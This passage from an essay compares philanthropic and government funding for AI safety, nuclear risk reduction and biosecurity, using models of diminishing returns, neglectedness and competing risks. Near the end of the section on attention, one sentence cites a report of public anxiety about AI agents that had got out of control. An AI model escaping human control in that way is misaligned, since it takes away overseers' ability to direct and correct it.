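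A more realistic model gives the first dollar a finite value. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is proportional to p ÷ ($20 million + x), where p is the risk's probability and x is the money it has already received. That value halves by the time a risk has received $20 million. The $20 million is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. If A is a hundred times as likely as B, A should get the first $1.98 billion, so a planner with $1 billion should spend nothing on B. If A is 5.4 times as likely, B should start to receive money once A has $88 million. If AI were 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, as in the 2024 calculation, AI should get the first $34 trillion. Someone who believes that ratio and cares only about extinction is right to put everything into AI.

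Increasing returns can also favour concentration. In some problems, nearly all the benefit comes when the last piece is in place. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of AI safety, which would fit this pattern if any deviation from a perfect design could still be disastrous. Splitting a budget between two such problems may leave both unsolved. But the likelier catastrophe isn't always the right one to choose, because solving it may cost more than the budget allows. If A is likelier but costs $5 billion to solve, and B costs $500 million, someone with $1 billion can finish only B.

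According to 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, returns can increase within an organisation or while fewer than 100 people work on an issue, but they usually diminish across a whole field. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that someone who doesn't know how much a solution will cost should expect diminishing returns even if success comes all at once. If the cost is equally likely to be $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same chance of success, so expected returns are logarithmic.

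### One donor and the whole community

All these splits apply to a planner who controls the entire budget. A small donor adds to what others already spend and so faces a simpler problem.

Landsburg uses calculus to argue for giving to a single charity, and *The one charity theorem* presents the argument as a short informal proof. A small gift barely changes any charity's marginal value, so the good it does is approximately the sum of the amounts given to each charity, each multiplied by that charity's marginal value. The donor maximizes this sum by giving everything to the charity with the highest marginal value. Uncertainty doesn't change this, because the donor can include it in the estimate of each charity's value.

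The proof fails for large gifts, which can substantially reduce the value of the next dollar. Under logarithmic returns, a $1,000 gift to a field with $10 million lowers that value by about 0.01 percent, while a $10 million gift halves it. The proof also fails if a charity needs a specific sum to reach a goal and the donor can predict that a gift will complete that sum.

So a small donor should usually choose one risk, but not necessarily the likelier one. Suppose A is a hundred times as likely as B, the two are equally tractable, and other people have already spent $990 million on A and $5 million on B. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar does about twice as much good on B. Someone with $1,000 should give all of it to B. A foundation with $100 million should give about $6 million to B and $94 million to A, because the first few million would bring B up to its ideal share. The donor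 and the foundation agree on the probabilities and are both trying to move the world's spending toward the same ideal split. Ord likewise advised individuals and small groups to focus on a single risk, even though under his principle the world's money should be spread over all of them.

In *On giving to charity*, the journalist Felix Salmon replies to Landsburg that people don't have a fixed sum for charity. He imagines someone who gives $1,000 to cancer research in January and then learns of an earthquake in Honduras. Most people would find another $500, and it would be perverse to tell them that they had finished giving for the year. This is a good objection to treating every gift to one cause as a loss to another, but it doesn't show how to divide a sum that someone has already decided to give.

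Salmon also worried about what would happen if everyone took Landsburg's advice. Few listeners think public radio is the worthiest cause, so it would get nothing and go off the air. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* argues that if everyone gives to the best option, it eventually has as much money as it can use well, and later donors move on to the next. This answers Salmon's worry if returns diminish enough for the first choice to lose its lead. His example is a hard case because he thinks no amount of giving would make starving children a less deserving cause than radio. AI safety would likewise keep its lead over nuclear war if it could absorb all the world's charity without its next dollar losing much value.

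Donors also need to know what others are doing. If thousands of them read the same ranking in the same week, they may together give the top cause too much. *Diversity In Giving* considers having each donor split gifts or choose partly at random, but splitting raises charities' processing costs. Donors could instead give through an intermediary, such as GiveWell, that can see the totals and pass the money on.

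People may also split their resources because they fear backing the wrong cause. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. He thinks the best reasons for splitting apply to large grant-makers rather than typical donors. One such reason is doubt about basic values. Open Philanthropy adopted "worldview diversification", putting substantial resources behind several moral and empirical outlooks, though not necessarily equal amounts.

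Careers resemble small donations in that one person can work on only one or two problems at a time, but their impact depends more on the person. 80,000 Hours allows up to four points for personal fit on a scale where every two points mean a tenfold difference in impact. An exceptional fit therefore counts for a hundred times as much as a bad one, the same ratio as between Ord's probabilities for AI and nuclear war. A gifted arms-control negotiator with no aptitude for AI work could accept Ord's ranking and still do more good by staying in arms control.

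### Unequal tractability

If tractability differs between risks, the k's no longer cancel. Under logarithmic returns, the best split is then proportional to k × p, so B should get more money than A whenever B's advantage in tractability is greater than A's advantage in likelihood.

AI and engineered pandemics could easily swap ranks in this way. Ord judged AI only three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. The 2022 critics argued that scientists understand biological risks fairly well and that most of the obstacles to reducing them involve engineering, regulation and policy. They noted that AI experts disagreed even about how a catastrophe would unfold. If work on pandemics is more than three times as tractable as work on AI, it should get the larger budget despite the lower probability.

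This objection has limits. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes as its baseline a problem that people have a 10 percent chance of solving by doubling their resources. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare. For a problem a tenth as tractable, even a thousandfold increase in resources would give only about a 10 percent chance of success. The essay argues that humanity could do better than that on most problems it can solve at all. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

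Cotton-Barratt reached a similar view with a different model. He estimates a problem's tractability as roughly q ÷ ln m, where q is the chance of solving it by the time total spending reaches m times the amount spent so far. If there is an even chance of success by a hundred times that amount, tractability is 0.5 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.11. If it takes ten thousand times that amount to reach an even chance, tractability is about 0.05. A hundredfold error about a problem's difficulty therefore changes its tractability by only a factor of two.

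The best defence of the premise of proportion is that likelihoods may differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of ten. A ranking by likelihood would then usually be close to a ranking by marginal value, before accounting for existing spending. 80,000 Hours is fairly confident that one problem is more pressing than another when their total scores differ by at least four points, which corresponds to a factor of a hundred. Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by just enough to reach that threshold if the two problems score equally on everything else. The gap between the superforecasters' extinction estimates is worth about a point and a half, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call.

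The defence is weaker for AI than for most problems, because the assumption that tractability varies little doesn't hold when nobody knows how to approach the problem. One commenter on the essay noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, saw no promising approach to the core problem. Another cited the grant-maker Luke Muehlhauser as saying that almost all the AI projects he looked into, at least in governance, were as likely to do harm as good. Later work may have improved the prospects in both areas. But if a project is as likely to raise a risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however probable the catastrophe.

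## Neglectedness and the competition for money and attention

The first people to fund a field can choose among all its projects. If they choose well, later funders find only weaker ones. So the less money a risk already receives, the better its best unfunded project is likely to be, which is why effective altruists look for neglected problems.

Defenders of nuclear work can accept all the probabilities in the likelihood argument and still answer it by appealing to neglectedness. They need to show only that AI already gets more money than its greater danger warrants. Whether it does depends on whose money one counts and on whether a small budget is a sign of missed opportunities.

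### When a small budget misleads

A field may be poor because experienced funders looked and found little worth paying for. The best-documented case is the MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear work. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020, mainly to end the production of material for weapons and to protect the agreements and institutions that limit them. Outside evaluators found in 2020 that the grantees had made a significant difference, but saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals of a stronger nuclear regime by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. MacArthur gave a further $30 million to help the field through the foundation's last years of nuclear grantmaking, which ended in 2022.

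MacArthur's exit suggests that $100 million can't secure a treaty when governments don't want one, but it is much weaker evidence that the money achieved little. MacArthur had planned the programme to be time-limited, and the evaluators were asking whether it would reach very large goals by fixed dates. A donor wants to know what each extra dollar changed, and on that question the evaluators were fairly positive. They credited the grantees with small decreases in the production and storage of nuclear material, and with helping to keep governments talking to each other.

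The proposals that funders turn down are more direct evidence. In 2025 several foundations formed a consortium to pay for nuclear risk reduction. Its first call drew nearly 500 applications, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium awarded $5.4 million from over $68 million in promising proposals. The consortium therefore funded about 8 percent of the promising work by value. "Promising" is a looser standard than "worth funding", and Longview, which advises donors and belongs to the consortium, is raising money for nuclear work. Still, there would be unlikely to be so many promising proposals if the field had nothing left to do.

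The main shortage in AI safety seems to be of people. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its grantmaking on those subjects writes that staff time is the main limit on the team's impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If both funders are right, money is scarcer in nuclear work and skilled people are scarcer in AI safety, so a donor and a job-seeker who accept the same probabilities might sensibly choose different risks. More money for AI safety would still be useful, since Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to buy more computing power and offer higher salaries. But returns typically diminish when employers pay more to attract the same few people.

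Neglectedness can also be a misleading guide to young fields, where the next dollar may do more good than the last one did. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to new organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It expects many new donors and wants the field to be ready for them. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. This forecast is a reason to build up AI safety organisations now. It also means that AI safety may not stay neglected for long, which is a reason for a donor with other interests to leave it to the new donors.

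Sorting money by problem is difficult when one project serves several. In October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million initiative on AI and biosecurity. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest is for monitoring disease and developing medical countermeasures. One analyst might count all of this as AI spending and another as pandemic spending, and each would make the other field look more neglected. The same problem arises with nuclear grants, since Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) includes $400,000 for a programme that teaches nuclear policy and AI together.

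The United States plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the next decade. People who believe in deterrence think these weapons prevent nuclear war, which would make it one of the least neglected dangers, but advocates of disarmament regard the weapons as part of the danger. The figures below exclude spending on the weapons because spending totals can't settle this disagreement.

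### What funders spend

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to it in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers and donors, lists Coefficient Giving and ten other funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. Some money appears twice, because one funder gives through another, and the $350 million for Longview in 2026 comes from doubling the figure for the first half of the year. The digest's 2025 estimate for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, about $50 million more than the funder's own figure.

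Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who studies the culture of the technology industry, traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors concerned with existential risk from AI, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026, Weiss-Blatt's count was nearly $3 billion. That figure combines past donations with projected ones, so it shouldn't be compared with any field's annual budget.

Governments spend far less on AI safety. The American centre that tests new AI systems gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million, and in October the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute.

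Governments provide nearly all the money for work on nuclear risk. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts philanthropic funding at about $45 million a year worldwide, with less than half going to the work most relevant to catastrophe. The American government spends about $2.3 billion a year on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction. Longview warns of proposed cuts, but the main account in this area would grow slightly under the 2027 budget request, from $2.367 billion in 2026 to $2.390 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

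Longview says nobody fully replaced MacArthur's money. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, had expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after new funders such as Longview entered the field. Five months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with its charitable Future Fund. According to *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, the fund was going to provide about $10 million a year for nuclear work. Longview had hired experienced grantmakers to spend this money, and they were left with around $500,000 for 2023.

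Carnegie, now the largest philanthropic funder in the nuclear field, has given about $180 million since 1983, and MacArthur gave $460 million over the three decades before its last big programme. Without adjusting for inflation, these sums total about a third of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

### The marginal test

If returns are logarithmic and two risks are equally tractable, the next dollar does more good on the less likely risk when the likelier one's share of spending exceeds its share of the total risk. Dividing the ratio of the risks' probabilities by the ratio of spending on them shows how many times as much good the next dollar does on the likelier risk. AI safety gets about 40 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear risk reduction ($1.8 billion against $45 million). If spending on the American and British AI institutes and the American nuclear programmes is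 included, AI safety gets about 0.8 times as much as nuclear risk reduction.

| Risk estimates | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk | Better use of the next dollar, counting philanthropy only | Better use of the next dollar, counting governments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 | AI, by 2.5 times | AI, by 120 times |
| Superforecasters, extinction | about 5 | Nuclear, by 7 times | AI, by 7 times |
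| Superforecasters, death of a tenth of humanity | about 0.5 | Nuclear, by 80 times | Nuclear, by 1.6 times |
| 2024 calculation, extinction | 1.7 million | AI, by 40,000 times | AI, by 2 million times |

On Ord's figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, but an extra philanthropic dollar is now only two and a half times as valuable when spent on AI. In 2025, when AI philanthropy was about $550 million, it was about eight times as valuable. The advantage would disappear if AI philanthropy reached $4.5 billion a year while nuclear philanthropy stayed where it is. If Ransohoff's estimate is right, the new donors could raise AI philanthropy to that level by spending less than 1 percent of their $370 billion on AI safety each year.

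The superforecasters' extinction estimates give opposite answers depending on whether government money counts. It should count to the extent that it pays for work donors would otherwise fund. Suppose this is true of a fraction f of government spending in each field. In millions of dollars, the two fields tie when

(1,800 + 90f) ÷ (45 + 2,300f) = 5.4

which gives an f of about an eighth. If governments duplicate more of the donors' work than that, the next dollar should go to AI, and if they duplicate less, it should go to nuclear war. Longview says philanthropy pays for work that governments and militaries cannot or will not do. That suggests a low f, though a fundraiser would naturally stress what governments leave undone. The calculation also leaves out what AI companies spend on the safety of their own systems. Counting some of that would help the case for nuclear work.

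Neglectedness can also favour AI. The US federal budget has 230 times as much money for nuclear risk reduction as for the centre that tests AI. Even if nuclear war is twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, as the superforecasters thought, the test implies that the next federal dollar would do far more good at the testing centre. So a legislator and a private donor who agree about the risks and apply the same test could reach opposite conclusions, because they add to different pools of money.

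The comparison between AI and engineered pandemics is closer. Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 when it published its figures. It expects to give AI safety at most seven times as much. Ord judged AI three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. If this were the only money in the two fields, the next dollar would do up to twice as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety. Health ministries and militaries also fund biosecurity, which could reverse that result.

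The test leaves out timing. Coefficient Giving is hurrying because its staff think AI may transform the world within a few years, after which money for AI safety might come too late. A nuclear war could happen in any year, so there will probably still be useful nuclear work to fund in a decade. This difference is a good reason to spend AI money early, and it can justify giving AI a larger share now than the ratios alone would support.

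### Whether attention is a fixed stock

The world's charitable budget isn't fixed, and neither is its interest in catastrophes, so not every dollar for AI is taken from something else. Still, concern about AI may have drawn money away from nuclear work. Coefficient Giving focused on AI and biosecurity after FTX collapsed, and didn't fill the gap in nuclear funding. 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025.

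The decline of nuclear philanthropy began much earlier, though. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* dates the withdrawal of major foundations, including Ford, to the first decade of the century, when hardly any donors funded AI safety. More recently, AI has brought some money into the nuclear field. Longview is the second-largest funder in the AI safety digest and also employs four full-time nuclear grantmakers. Its nuclear fund's first priority is how new military technologies, especially AI, affect deterrence.

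Most of the debate about competing concerns has been about AI alone. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the Washington Post ran a similar piece a week later. It quoted critics who said that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this complaint as the distraction argument:

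1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, it helps AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

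Swoboda and colleagues mostly attack the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives do dominate policy debates, as in many industries, but tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians can still put present harms first, as California's governor did in 2024 when he signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

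The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, and cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became prominent. That evidence is limited, because interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. They also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing about existential risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so critics may want a more independent assessment.

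Experiments avoid the problem with trends by comparing people who read different things at the same time. Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people who become more worried about one danger worry less about others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of it in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't reduce that concern. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

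*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and cites the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, but the experiments don't support so strong a statement. Survey respondents can call every danger serious, while a legislator who spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another. Participants also saw only a few headlines, far less than people see in years of news coverage. And since the experiments compared two kinds of worry about AI, they don't show whether fear of AI crowds out fear of nuclear war.

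Extinction warnings may not draw much public attention away from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. In their message tests, more immediate harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health raised concern more. If that is right, campaigners against existential risk have reason to talk about present harms too. The distinction between present harms and existential risk has also become less clear since the tests. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported growing public anxiety about AI agents that had got out of control.

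Expert time is the resource closest to being fixed. An official who spends a year negotiating rules for AI can't spend the same year on arms control, and training a replacement takes far longer than moving a grant. The distraction argument is therefore stronger when it concerns experts' time than when it concerns the public's attention, and a survey of newspaper readers can't test this stronger version. It applies most to the few people who understand both AI and nuclear weapons, since each field would lose their expertise if they worked only on the other.

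## How independent risks affect each other's priority

Two risks can affect each other's priority even when neither makes the other more likely. Suppose two independent catastrophes would each kill everyone, and their probabilities are p and q. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, so its chance of survival is

(1 − p) × (1 − q)

If two independent catastrophes have probabilities p and q, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − p) × (1 − q). Removing the first risk raises this chance to 1 − q, a gain of p × (1 − q). The gain is smaller than p because escaping the first catastrophe achieves nothing if the second one happens.

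If two independent catastrophes have probabilities of 90 percent and 10 percent, the chance of survival is 9 percent. Removing only the larger risk raises it to 90 percent, a gain of 81 points. Removing only the smaller risk raises it to 10 percent, a gain of 1 point. Removing both gains 91 points, which is 9 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 9 points come from cases in which both catastrophes would have happened, so removing only one would have saved nobody.

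This changes the size of the gains, but removing the likelier risk still does more good, since p × (1 − q) is larger than q × (1 − p) whenever p is larger than q. It also increases the ratio between the gains. In the example, the first risk is nine times as likely as the second, but removing it does 81 times as much good.

### Dividing a budget between independent risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked whether a society should spread its money over several independent risks or spend it all on the most probable cause of extinction. In their model, money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to "addressability", which is how much a given sum would add to that chance.

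In this model, a small improvement can matter a great deal when the chance of survival is low. Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) rather than 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent). The five-point improvement is worth more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving both risks, while the forty-point improvement exactly doubles it.

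In the model, splitting a budget between risks can be better even when returns on each risk are linear. Suppose there are two risks, each with a 50 percent chance of survival, and the budget can add 40 percentage points to either chance. Spending everything on one risk gives an overall chance of survival of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, while an even split gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The benefit of splitting is negligible if each chance of survival starts at 90 percent and the budget can add only 5 points. The overall chance is then 85.5 percent if everything goes to one risk and just under 85.6 percent with an even split.

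Elga and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 2,072 American adults, who had to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly. They responded sensibly to differences in addressability but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Participants made the same mistake even when they were told how many times larger each survival chance would become if the whole budget went to that risk. This gives some support to the suspicion that people choose balanced portfolios mostly because they like balance. But many of the problems involved very high risks, and all assumed linear returns. If returns diminish, a more even split may be right.

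In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect is modest when every risk is below 10 percent. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, raising the first chance slightly does 10 percent more good than raising the second by the same amount. If the first chance is 80 percent, it does about 24 percent more good. Elga added that Ord makes a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice*, noting that the effect matters very little when all the risks are close to zero.

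Ord could therefore use a simpler comparison in the main text. According to *A Critique of The Precipice*, his sixth chapter treats the relative value of removing two risks as roughly the ratio of their probabilities. For Ord's estimates of AI and nuclear war, that ratio is 100, while the exact relative value is 111 if the risks are independent.

Each additional independent risk, with probability r, multiplies the gain from removing either of these two by 1 − r, so both gains shrink but their ratio stays the same. If Ord's total of 1 in 6 comes from independent risks, the other risks reduce the value of removing the nuclear risk by about a sixth.

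### Competing causes of death

Economists have studied a similar problem in medicine, where a person who avoids one disease may soon die of another. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue that evaluators may underestimate programmes against a single disease, because protection against one disease can reduce deaths from others. Their argument challenges the common complaint that such programmes save people who will die of something else anyway.

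The reasoning is easiest to follow when people know the date of each threat. Suppose someone would die of cancer at 60 or, if cured, of heart disease at 70. Money spent on the heart is wasted until cancer treatment has added ten years. After that, both diseases would kill at 70, so living longer requires treating both. People therefore tend to spend in a way that makes the dates equal, and a subsidy for cancer treatment gives them a reason to look after their hearts.

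If catastrophes came with known dates, this would be an excellent argument for exclusive attention to the earliest one, at least until work on it had pushed its date back to that of the next. But Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, shows that the argument for equal dates fails when people don't know how long they will live. In the simplest case, each cause has a constant yearly chance of killing, called its hazard rate, and life expectancy is

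1 ÷ (sum of the hazard rates)

If two independent risks have rates of 0.09 and 0.01 a year, life expectancy is 10 years. Halving the larger rate raises it to about 18 years, while halving the smaller one raises it to only 10.5. Work on the smaller risk still helps, because that risk might have struck first, but it achieves much less.

Chang concludes that cutting the deadliest cause improves survival more than cutting any other cause by the same proportion. This is about as close as the medical literature comes to the likelihood argument, and it also depends on the cuts being proportionally equal. Even then, the best plan spends something on the other causes. Suppose that doubling the spending on any cause halves its hazard rate. Spending should then be proportional to the hazard that remains, so a cause that would be nine times as deadly as another at equal spending should get three times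 as much.

There is some evidence that people respond to competing risks as these models predict. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, found signs of this response in a United Nations immunisation programme. Rossi and Villar (2020), in *Private health investments under competing risks*, call the evidence from vaccination campaigns only suggestive, because the campaigns may have included other services that directly improved mothers' health.

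Rossi and Villar compared household spending in Senegal using surveys from 2006 and 2011, before and after the introduction of large subsidies for malaria prevention and treatment. Families in regions with a lot of malaria had been spending less on their children's health than families elsewhere, but they caught up after the subsidies. They also became more likely to seek care for other childhood illnesses, such as diarrhoea. Spending on adults, who are in less danger from malaria, showed no such catch-up. Rossi and Villar attribute this to families having seen less value in protecting a child from other diseases when they couldn't afford to protect the child from malaria.

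In the same way, reducing a large catastrophic risk makes work on the smaller ones more valuable. If the risks are 90 and 10 percent, eliminating the smaller one raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point, but by ten points if the larger one has already been eliminated. The effect is much smaller with Ord's estimates, where eliminating AI risk would make nuclear work only about 11 percent more valuable. The families' example is also a poor guide to timing, because they could wait for cheap bednets before paying for other care, whereas a nuclear war might happen before AI is made safe.

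### When prevention is expensive

Independent risks are complements: reducing one increases the value of reducing the other, because the chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each. The cost of prevention can have the opposite effect. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) asked which of several catastrophes a society should avert when averting each would take a noticeable share of its total consumption.

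One way to measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe is willingness to pay, the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avert it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis judges each project separately by comparing this figure with the project's cost. That works for a dam, which hardly changes a country's total consumption. But a project that takes a third of consumption leaves people so much poorer that giving up more would hurt them more. The value of each large project therefore depends on which others society is paying for.

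#### Two catastrophes

Their simplest example has two dates. Consumption today is 1. At the later date, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society averts them, and each will halve consumption. The value of consuming an amount C is −1/C, the usual formula for a relative risk aversion of 2. Risk aversion here measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. At 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.

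Before counting any costs, and ignoring any preference for having things sooner, total welfare at the two dates is:

- −(1 + 4) = −5 if society averts neither catastrophe, since later consumption is a quarter
- −(1 + 2) = −3 if it averts one, since later consumption is a half
- −(1 + 1) = −2 if it averts both

Giving up a fraction w of consumption at both dates divides these welfare figures by 1 − w. With the second threat present, society would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert the first, because −3 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = −5. Without the second threat, averting the first would raise welfare from −3 to −2, and society would give up at most 33%. The second threat raises this amount because it makes the future poorer, so protecting what remains is worth more.

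Society would pay 0.60 of its consumption to avert both catastrophes, which is less than twice the 0.40 it would pay to avert either one alone. Suppose each project costs 0.35. Each seems worthwhile alone, because 0.35 is less than 0.40. But welfare is highest, at −4.62, if society averts exactly one. Averting both gives −4.73, which is still better than doing nothing. Society should therefore neglect one catastrophe completely in this case, but it can't use likelihood to choose which, because the two are identical.

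#### The best single choice and the best set

Martin and Pindyck then let catastrophes strike at random, more than once, at known average rates. They convert each project's willingness to pay w and cost c into measures of utility. With a risk aversion of 2, these are

B = 1 ÷ (1 − w) − 1

K = 1 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

The benefits of several projects add up, while their costs multiply. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest score, where the score is

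(1 + sum of the B's) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)'s)

In one example with three catastrophes, averting the first costs a third of consumption and people are willing to pay half, so K is 0.5 and B is 1. Averting each of the other two costs a fifth and people are willing to pay three eighths, so K is 0.25 and B is 0.6 for each.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| First only | 1.33 |
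| Second only, or third only | 1.28 |
| First and one of the others | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

If society can avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the first, but the best set consists of the other two. Together, those two projects cost 36 percent of consumption, only slightly more than the first project's 33 percent, and their combined benefit is 1.2, compared with 1 for the first. A planner who starts with the best single project and keeps adding the next best would stop at the first and one other, and so miss the best set.

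Independent risks affect each other's priority, which is a problem for the intuitive advice to deal with the greatest danger first and then consider the rest. This matters less for a donor with $1,000, who is choosing a single use for the money.

#### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck also tried their method on seven real dangers. The table shows their assumptions and the best set for two levels of risk aversion. Economists commonly use risk-aversion values from 2 to 5.

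| Catastrophe | Average number a year | Expected loss of consumption | Cost of averting it, as a share of consumption | Avert at risk aversion 2? | Avert at risk aversion 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 0.02 | about 17% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | Yes | No |
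| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | No | No |

At a risk aversion of 4, society should avert the climate catastrophe and accept bioterrorism, although bioterrorism is ten times as frequent, costs less to prevent, and has a larger expected annual loss (0.12 percent of consumption against 0.08 percent). The climate catastrophe takes priority because its losses are much deeper when it occurs, and high risk aversion gives deep losses extra weight. At a risk aversion of 2, willingness to pay is almost the same for both, so bioterrorism takes priority because it costs less to prevent.

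A defender of the likelihood argument can fairly reply that these two catastrophes aren't equally bad, so the comparison doesn't meet the argument's premise of equal stakes. Martin and Pindyck's results partly support the defender. They prove that if the best plan averts one catastrophe, it also averts any other with a higher benefit and a lower cost. In their model, averting the likelier of two equally severe catastrophes has the higher benefit. If it is also cheaper, society should never avert only the less likely one. If it costs more, the best plan may leave the likelier one out. Even when the best plan includes the likelier one, it may include the less likely one too.

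Very high risk aversion comes closest to a general case for working on only one catastrophe. For any given costs (c) and willingness to pay (w), if risk aversion is high enough, it is best to avert only the catastrophe with the largest (1 − c) ÷ (1 − w), which is not necessarily the most likely one. As risk aversion rises, a catastrophe can drop off the list of those worth averting and later return. Martin and Pindyck found this in an experiment with eight catastrophes whose costs and benefits they drew at random. When risk aversion was below 3, the catastrophes worth averting included one they called "doomsday". At 3, society should avert three others and accept doomsday, at 4 it should avert two others and accept doomsday, and at 5 it should avert only doomsday.

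When risk aversion is 1, which economists call log utility, the simple rule is correct, and society should avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of averting it exceeds the cost, whatever it does about the others.

#### Reducing a risk without eliminating it

Real policies usually make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. Martin and Pindyck extend the model to cover such policies, and whether society should spend anything on a given risk then depends on how the cost of protection rises. If the first small reduction in each risk is nearly free and complete protection is impossibly expensive, society should spend something on every risk. If each further reduction takes the same proportion of remaining consumption as the last, society should normally eliminate some risks, ignore others and partly reduce at most one. So a case for neglecting a risk completely needs evidence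 about the cheapest measures against it, not just evidence that solving the whole problem would be expensive.

#### What the model leaves out

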